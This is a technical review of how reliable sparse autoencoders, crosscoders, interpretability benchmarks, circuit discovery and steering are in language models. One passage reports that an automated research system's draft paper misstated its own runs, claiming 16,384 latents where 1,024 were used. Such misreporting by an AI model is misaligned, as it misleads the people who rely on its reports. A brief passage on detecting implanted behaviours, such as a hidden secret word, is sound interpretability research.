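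The two designs were indistinguishable on the standard scores. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their interpretability scores were within 0.01 points of each other. Results also varied between seeds. In three runs with the same settings, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen every time, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama only twice. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the design had trouble with "mirror features", which Jiralerspong and Bricken link to the earlier Anthropic findings.

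Narrow fine-tuning is the hardest case, as BatchTopK's two empty rows suggest. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that small, rare changes add too little to the reconstruction error to win a place among the active latents. They set aside 20% of the latents as shared and add a loss that the remaining latents must reduce by predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

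$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\|(x^{ft} - x^{base}) - (W_{dec}^{ft} - W_{dec}^{base})\,z_{\Delta}\big\|^2$$

Here $ft$ stands for the fine-tuned model and $z_{\Delta}$ contains only the non-shared latents. They tested this on ten models with deliberately implanted behaviours, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. For each model they examined the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms, and they report finding latents that could strengthen or weaken the implanted behaviour. Explained variance was typically within one or two percentage points of the standard crosscoder's, so it did not reveal the improvement.

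The implanted behaviours give these tests a known answer, as Bal's control cells did for toy networks. But examining three latents per model can show only that the method finds the change, not how many of its other apparently exclusive latents are false. Latent scaling on the full set would help answer that.

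## Scores that fail to detect a bad autoencoder

Most of the faulty tools described so far had respectable scores. Minder's L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance, and Huben's SAE had almost no dead latents. Neither measure evaluates individual latents, so researchers also use SAEBench, the suite of tests that Ghosh and colleagues ran at four token budgets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the suite and found that two of its scores can rank worse SAEs above better ones. Other researchers put random weights into the network or the SAE and found that several scores barely fell.

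### What the scores measure

Chanin examined six scores. Two are versions of sparse probing, which here can use several latents at once. The standard version has five labelled datasets, and sae-probes has 113. A third score is automated interpretability, the test of written descriptions. RAVEL tests editing, for example by changing latents so that the network places Paris in Japan but still has its residents speak French. Its disentanglement score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

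Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is male and everyone else is female, so the classifier can identify doctors by gender. SCR deletes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

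$A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the clean one 90% and the repaired one 75%, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. If deleting the nurse classifier's latents lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 5 on average, TPP is 0.15. Both tests normally use $N = 10$.

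### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin ran the tests five times on a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the tests' random seed. Any difference between runs was therefore noise. If a score has standard deviation $s$ across runs, a gap between two SAEs scored once each is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable gap |
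|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable gap is larger than the score itself. Ghosh's automated interpretability scores differed by only 0.006 between 5 million and 500 million tokens, which is well within the noise shown in the table. Comparing two training methods requires an even wider margin, because retraining an SAE adds variation that this experiment leaves out.

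### Scores during training

A useful score should rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular checkpoints. Scores for automated interpretability, RAVEL disentanglement and both kinds of probing rose in all four. TPP fell in all four when it deleted 50 or more latents. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at $N = 10$, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The total declines over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin analysed, about 0.09 and 0.05, are larger than the noise in the table, so a researcher who relied on SCR would have stopped training early.

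Even a score that rises reliably is hard to use when an SAE comes with only one checkpoint, because nobody knows what the score would be after more training. Severe undertraining is still visible in the scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on 1 million and 1 billion tokens. The SAEs trained on fewer tokens had much lower explained variance, and their explanation scores were much lower in later layers but only slightly lower in the earliest ones. Milder undertraining is easier to miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

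For each score, Chanin also divided the spread between the four SAEs by the score's fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Chanin regards choosing the best SAE from one checkpoint as roughly a coin flip when the ratio is below 2. Reconstruction error separates SAEs best, but the experiments with L0 showed that it can be lower for the worse dictionary.

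Similar SAEs were even harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures or the share of live latents. The other three were RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of sae-probes.

### Synthetic data with known features

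A score can be steady and rise with training but still measure the wrong thing. Checking for that requires SAEs whose quality is known, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It works like the toy networks with known answers, but on a much larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The program generates each activation vector in four steps:

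1. Draw a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and switch the feature on if the number passes a threshold. The thresholds make the commonest features about 800 times as frequent as the rarest.
2. Switch off any feature whose parent is off, and keep at most one child of each parent. A "dog" feature, for instance, needs "animal" to be on and excludes "bird".
3. Give each active feature a strength, and scale children by the strength of their parent.
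4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a constant offset.

About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees of 85 features each. Vectors contain 34 active features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100.

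They describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which the benchmark makes true by construction, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work, because a real network may store some concepts in other ways.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models, because the benchmark reproduces five patterns already seen in them. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs show the reverse. This is encouraging, but the evidence for both of those patterns in language models comes from SAEBench, so using SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench is partly circular. Results on simpler synthetic data don't always transfer. TopK recovered nearly all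 the features in one *Sanity Checks* experiment but had no similar advantage on Gemma.

### Agreement with the true features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, of five types at seven levels of L0. He ranked them by the average similarity between their latents and the true features, then checked whether each score gave a similar ranking, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

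Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that involve features common enough for the SAE to learn. But a mediocre dictionary can still get a nearly perfect probing score. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

| Score | $N = 10$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 500$ |
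|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP agreed better with quality when it tested features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn. Chanin takes this as a sign that TPP responds to some kind of mixing between common and rare features. TPP seems to agree fairly well with quality on common features at $N = 500$, but its score also falls during training in that setting.

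SCR looks better at its standard setting, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A likely reason is that SCR deletes a fixed number of latents, $N$. The unwanted attribute in these tests is one feature or a combination of two, so a perfect SAE stores it in one or two latents, and any further deletions remove other features. That would also explain why SCR gets worse as $N$ grows.

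SCR's result at $N = 10$ is also fragile. Its correlation rose to 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and fell to −0.10 when features were 1.5 times as common. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are not very reliable.

### Deliberately broken SAEs

Chanin also broke a Gemma Scope SAE on purpose. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so a latent for French text might add the direction for legal terms. Another had random weights but the same L0 as the original SAE.

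| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing and automated interpretability scores because they use only the encoder. These scores therefore can't support a claim about the effect of steering a network with a latent's decoder direction. All six scores were lower for the random SAE, but without the original SAE for comparison, a reader could mistake 0.744 for the score of a weak SAE that had learned something.

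Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement. Chanin advises against SCR, TPP and the two results that make up RAVEL disentanglement. SCR can still expose a completely broken SAE, as the table shows. TPP's drop is less convincing, at only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the original's score. Two of the recommended scores, automated interpretability and RAVEL, were not tested against true features because they need real text. Random networks provide a different test for automated interpretability.

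### Explanations of random networks

Explanation scores are still commonly used as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a network designed to be interpretable and 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary network. Guessing would score 0.5. If such scores reflect what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of activations from each of these versions:

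- the normal trained network
- the network as it was before training
- the trained network with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same random replacement, but keeping the learned embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input)
- a control in which the trained network received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice

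A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents from each SAE. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the latent's activity. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Random networks scored lower on the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores distinguished random from trained one-layer networks. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

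The descriptions can sound much more abstract than the latents are. In layer 20 of one random network, a latent's strongest examples were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks. If a share $p_v$ of a latent's activation falls on token $v$, the latent's token entropy is

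$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The "Stark" latent has an entropy of 0, and a latent spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, as latents responded to ideas that many words can express, and stayed lower in the random networks. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and matched their descriptions well.

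Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar result with a random GPT-2 that they used as a control. SAEs trained on it could still get high explanation scores, even though far fewer of their latents were stable across seeds. The scores also need a baseline. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 test passages for each latent were chosen because the latent was active there, so answering "active" every time would score about 86%. Within a trained network, the scores are still somewhat informative, since stable latents got perfect scores 4.5 times as often as unstable ones.

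### Whether random networks contain real structure

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to their own control. A random network still processes text, and text has structure, so an SAE may be describing something real. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

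$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE could still find them. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network made the data easier to reconstruct from few latents, even when the input was Gaussian noise. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than the text.

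The controls support much of this objection. Explanation scores stayed high when each token had a random but consistent vector, and fell to near chance when the vectors were no longer consistent. An SAE can learn a latent for a word as long as the word has the same vector each time. The "Stark" latent does detect "Stark", even though its description is wrong.

Gerasimov's result is harder to reconcile with the objection. If a random GPT-2 simply represented each token as one direction, different SAEs should at least learn the same latents for the most common tokens. The test isn't decisive, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had 16,384 latents, so different runs could combine the rarer tokens in different ways. But the drop in stability suggests that the structure in the random network doesn't favour one set of latents.

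Even if the objection is correct, it supports the SAE and not the score. If a latent that detects a single word can score well in a network that has learned nothing, a high score is not evidence of learned computation. Board reconstruction in OthelloGPT separated trained from random networks much better, because the state of the board depends on many moves and can't be read from a single token.

### SAEs with random parts

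*Sanity Checks* keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random instead. One version freezes the decoder's random directions and trains only the encoder. Another freezes the random encoder and trains only the decoder and the activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

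| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that its random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every score. The headline figures compare the trained SAE with the frozen decoder on probing and with the soft-frozen one on RAVEL. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds, about a third of the probing and RAVEL comparisons showed no significant benefit from training the whole SAE.

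The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. The paper calculates that a given feature has a chance of only about $10^{-316}$ of lying within reach of any latent, where "within reach" means a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. But a latent can keep 0.8 of its random start $w$ and use the rest of its length to point towards a feature $f$ that is perpendicular to $w$:

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

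Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. So training can still move every latent much closer to a real feature.

The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is completely free to learn, which helps explain why the SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Explanation scores are therefore sensitive to a random encoder but don't test the decoder.

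Some of the RAVEL results may show only that the test didn't work. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, whether trained or partly random. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others.

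## Circuit and steering results that others tried to reproduce

Researchers also use latents to make larger claims, such as how a network arrives at an answer or which direction to push its activations to change what it writes. When someone repeats such a study and gets a different result, the cause may be the SAE, another setting, or the method built on top of the SAE.

Sometimes the SAE is plainly the problem. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system that tried to replicate an SAE study. In its SAEs, 81.6% of latents were inactive and the explained variance was negative, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Repeat runs gave identical results on nine measures, so they weren't separate runs. The draft paper claimed 16,384 latents, but the run had used 1,024. The rating for the system's writing still reached 8 out of 10. Explained variance and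 the number of inactive latents are enough to reject these SAEs. The cases below are harder to diagnose.

### A circuit-discovery algorithm on GPT-2 small

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced an algorithm that finds circuits made of SAE latents, and claimed that such a circuit "explains how model behaviors arise". David Udell and a team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, reran the algorithm on GPT-2 small and reported a negative result on LessWrong.

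The algorithm scores each latent by its activation $f$ and its effect on the prediction loss $L$:

$$n_f = f \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

If a latent has an activation of 3 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the score is −0.6, meaning the latent lowers the loss by about 0.6. The algorithm keeps the latents with the largest scores at each stage of the network and draws connections between them. A connection from one latent to another estimates how much of the first latent's effect passes through the second. An early latent can also affect a late one through latents in between, so the team subtracted these indirect effects to avoid counting them twice.

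The method passed a first check on the prompt "Copyright (C". It gave the highest rank to a latent for words that begin with C, one of the latents Udell had previously found to keep the same meaning from layer to layer. The team then looked at the top latent just before the output on five prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-2's top next token | What the top latent promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | closing parenthesis (82%) | closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
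| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan (81%) | surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again (95%) | capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question (6%) | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello (9%) | code |

The team counted only the first and fourth as correct. That is a little harsh on the second, since a latent for the surnames of people named Michael is a reasonable partial explanation of "Jordan". The earlier parts of the circuits are less convincing. For each of the two correct latents, the strongest influences were two latents with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Two of these three were the same for both prompts, a copyright notice and a line from *Hamlet*, which have little in common. Those two latents may be active on most text, which could be checked from their densities.

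The result is consistent with the original measurements. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Marks and colleagues scored their circuits by faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value, and completeness measures how much disappears when the circuit itself is set to its average value. A circuit can score well on both and still be unreadable, so the replication counts against the claim that these circuits explain behaviour, at least on these five prompts.

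Udell's team blames the use of a separate SAE at each point in the network, because they think such local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation. They point to Anthropic's later work with cross-layer transcoders. These predict the outputs of MLP layers instead of reconstructing activations, and each latent can contribute to several later layers. Anthropic used them to describe how Claude adds two-digit numbers.

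An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* supports this explanation. Li changed one latent in Pythia-70M and predicted the effect on latents two layers later. When the prediction passed through the latents of the SAE in between, its error was 0.884, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Even with the exact activations of those middle latents, the error was 0.996. When the prediction used the network's own activations until the last step, the error fell to 0.053. The middle SAE fails to reconstruct part of the change, and the next layer depends on that part. The original algorithm keeps such errors in the circuit as extra nodes, which preserves the information but doesn't make it readable.

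Cross-layer transcoders may not solve this completely, because their graphs contain error nodes too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports conflicting results from comparisons of ordinary transcoders with SAEs. One study found transcoders equal or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while another found them worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Udell's team doesn't report trying other SAEs, so poor training remains possible. Changes to the layer and the weights raised Huben's OthelloGPT count from 9 to 33, so SAE settings could matter here too. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders that the interpretability company Goodfire trained for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens. Running the same five prompts through those transcoders would directly test the team's explanation.

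### Carrying a circuit from one seed to another

Many latents don't reappear when an SAE trains with a new seed, so a circuit made of latents can't reappear unchanged either. Li tested how much of one could be translated. The circuit here is an attribution graph, which lists how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next:

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

$D$ contains the decoder directions of the first SAE and $E$ the encoder directions of the second. $J$ describes how a small change in the first layer's activations changes the next layer's. Only $E$ and $D$ depend on the SAEs, since $J$ belongs to the network. Suppose that every direction in run A is a mixture of directions in run B. The matrix $M$ lists the mixtures for the decoder, so $D_A = D_B M$. The matrix $N$ does the same for the encoder, so $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting both into the formula for A's graph gives

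$$W_A = N\,E_B\,J\,D_B\,M = N\,W_B\,M$$

and A's graph follows exactly from B's, even if no latent in A has a partner in B.

Li used the same Pythia-70M SAEs as in the experiment on shared starting weights, with 32 of 16,384 latents active per token. Each direction could be a mixture of up to 32 directions from the other run. A score of 1 means the translated graph is exact, and 0 means it is no better than a graph of zeros.

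| Part of A's graph to reproduce | Translation from B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | one-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| All latents | mixtures | 0.57 |
| Active latents only | mixtures of all B's latents | 0.85 |
| Active latents only | mixtures of B's active latents | 0.47 |

The last row matters most because researchers normally draw these graphs with active latents only. To see where the loss comes from, suppose a latent in A is 0.7 of latent B1 plus 0.7 of latent B2. On some token, B1 has a pre-activation of 0.90, B2 has 0.48, and the lowest value in B's top 32 is 0.50. Run B keeps B1 and sets B2 to zero. Leaving out biases, A's latent has a pre-activation of $0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.7 \times 0.48 \approx 0.97$, which could easily be enough to make it active in A. B's graph then contains only the half of that latent's connections that go through B1. Such mixtures are common, since only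 20% of decoder directions had a good fit to a single direction from the other run.

The example also suggests why the missing latents tend to lie just below the cutoff. A's pre-activation is a positive mixture of B's, so a latent that scores highly in A usually consists of latents that score fairly highly in B, and those that miss the cutoff tend to miss it narrowly. Li checked this by restoring some of B's inactive latents. Restoring the 10% closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. However, "just below" is loose, because 10% of the inactive latents is about 1,600, compared with 32 active ones.

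Different starting weights explain little of the drop in score. The score fell by 0.38 between runs with different starting weights, and by 0.34 between two runs with the same starting weights that saw the data in a different order. Agreement between these SAEs rose with the training budget, so more training might help.

The abrupt TopK cutoff makes attribution graphs less accurate even within a single run. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, deleting one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. An attribution graph holds the active set fixed, and on the main public pair its median error in predicting the next layer's activations was 0.739. Reselecting the active latents after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121. With ReLU SAEs, whose activations fade to zero gradually, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075.

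Better predictions of the latents did not give better predictions of the network's output. On a subject-verb agreement test, the corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

Circuits can also vary when the SAE stays the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits on Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of example texts. Of the connections found in either draw, 77% appeared in both for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which a gradient-based discovery method called EAP-IG gave substantially different circuits across runs, even on the same data. Researchers should therefore rerun the circuit search with the same SAE before attributing differences between circuits to the SAE's seed.

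*CircuitSteer* then averaged the decoder directions in each circuit into a steering vector, a direction to add to the activations. These vectors were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. A steering result can therefore reproduce even when the circuit used to build the vector doesn't.

### Steering Llama with public SAEs

Templeton and colleagues claimed that SAEs find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that researchers can use these features to steer the model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version steered with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which the public could talk to for 24 hours in 2024. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested both claims in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They had no access to Claude's activations, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and the public Llama Scope SAEs, which have about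 32,000 latents for each of 32 layers. Anthropic's SAEs had between 1 million and 34 million. The study therefore tests whether the findings generalize, not whether Anthropic's own results were correct.

The replication reproduced the basic findings. A latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With the latent turned up, the completion was coffee. Latents for sadness, for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also steered the text in line with their labels.

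Other latents behaved less predictably:

| Latent's label | Steering strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| references to coffee | −20, in a sentence about a funeral | avoids "coffin" and uses words such as "casket" |
| tennis | 1, then 2 | favourite sport is soccer, then tennis |
| effects of coffee on health | 5, then 6 or 8 | favourite drink is coffee, then hot tea |
| pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | example of a bird is the American robin each time |

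Whether a latent responded also depended on context. One labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to "coffee" alone but did respond after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

Some of these failures are errors in the labels, which a language model wrote. The first latent in the table responds to the letters "coff", and turning it down suppresses words that contain them. Its activation and effect agree, and only the label is wrong. The labels also poorly distinguished five coffee latents in layer 18. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten suitable terms for each latent, and the intended latent scored highest on only two of the five lists.

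The units of steering strength probably explain part of the sensitivity to layer. Anthropic set strength as a multiple of a latent's maximum activation. The Llama study, according to its appendix, multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the strength, regardless of the latent's usual activation. Ronge and colleagues found that coffee latents had larger activations in deeper layers. If the network's activations grow in the same way, a fixed strength makes a relatively large change in an early layer and a small one in a late layer, which matches the pattern they saw. Scaling the strength to the typical activations at each layer would show how much of the fragility remains.

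Soccer may have appeared by chance. Llama sampled its words partly at random, and the examples show only one 70-token continuation per steering strength, all with the same random seed. Weak steering could have changed which sport came up without making soccer more likely. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each strength would settle this.

The SAEs themselves also show signs of trouble. One latent labelled as climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, and several others were active on more than 90%. A density histogram would reveal latents that are active this often. Some latents responded far more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to any word. Ronge and colleagues did not train any SAEs, so their study can't show whether more training or different settings would remove these latents.

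### Latents for reasoning

Labels are harder to check for an abstract concept than for a concrete one like coffee. Several teams have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and picking the latents whose activity differs most. In an ICML paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents detect reasoning or only the wording that goes with it. They required a reasoning latent to activate on reasoning, not activate on other text that uses the same phrases, and stay active when the reasoning is reworded.

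They selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then added a few of each latent's most strongly activating words to ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, including those with only small effects. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

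The second test covered 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. For each one, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, did the following:

1. It guessed what the latent detects, based on the texts that activate it.
2. It wrote text without reasoning that fitted the guess. This counted against the latent if the activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning examples.
3. It reworded reasoning that had activated the latent. This counted against the latent if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
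4. It repeated the process up to ten times, stopping early if it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

None of the 248 passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why an SAE might be biased toward such phrases. Suppose that activations during reasoning contain a fixed cue of size 1 in one direction, plus variation of total size 1 spread over 100 other directions, with only about 0.1 in each. With perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ reduces every activation by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8, while their theorem implies that at most about 5% of the squared size of the variation remains. They prove a similar result for TopK. Longer training would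 not help, because the loss is lowest when the SAE drops the variation.

The experiments don't show that this happened. Reasoning text differs from ordinary text in wording as well as content, so picking the latents that differ most between the two would favour those that respond to stock phrases, even with a perfect SAE. The problem may lie more in the selection method than in the SAE. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the network could spread information about reasoning over many latents, which their test of single latents would miss. An imperfect but useful detector could also fail the test. Running the same search on latents for simpler concepts would show how often a good latent passes.

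A small steering experiment amplified three of the candidate latents in Gemma-3-12B. None improved the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, or GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper describes the changes as minimal, but amplifying one latent lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. That latent may matter for reasoning, or steering this strongly may disrupt the model in general. Steering equally strongly in random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

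Agreement between seeds can't show whether a latent detects reasoning. The latents for reasoning steps in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* were highly reproducible across seeds, but the training runs all used the same kind of text, with the same stock phrases, so latents that detect those phrases could be just as reproducible.
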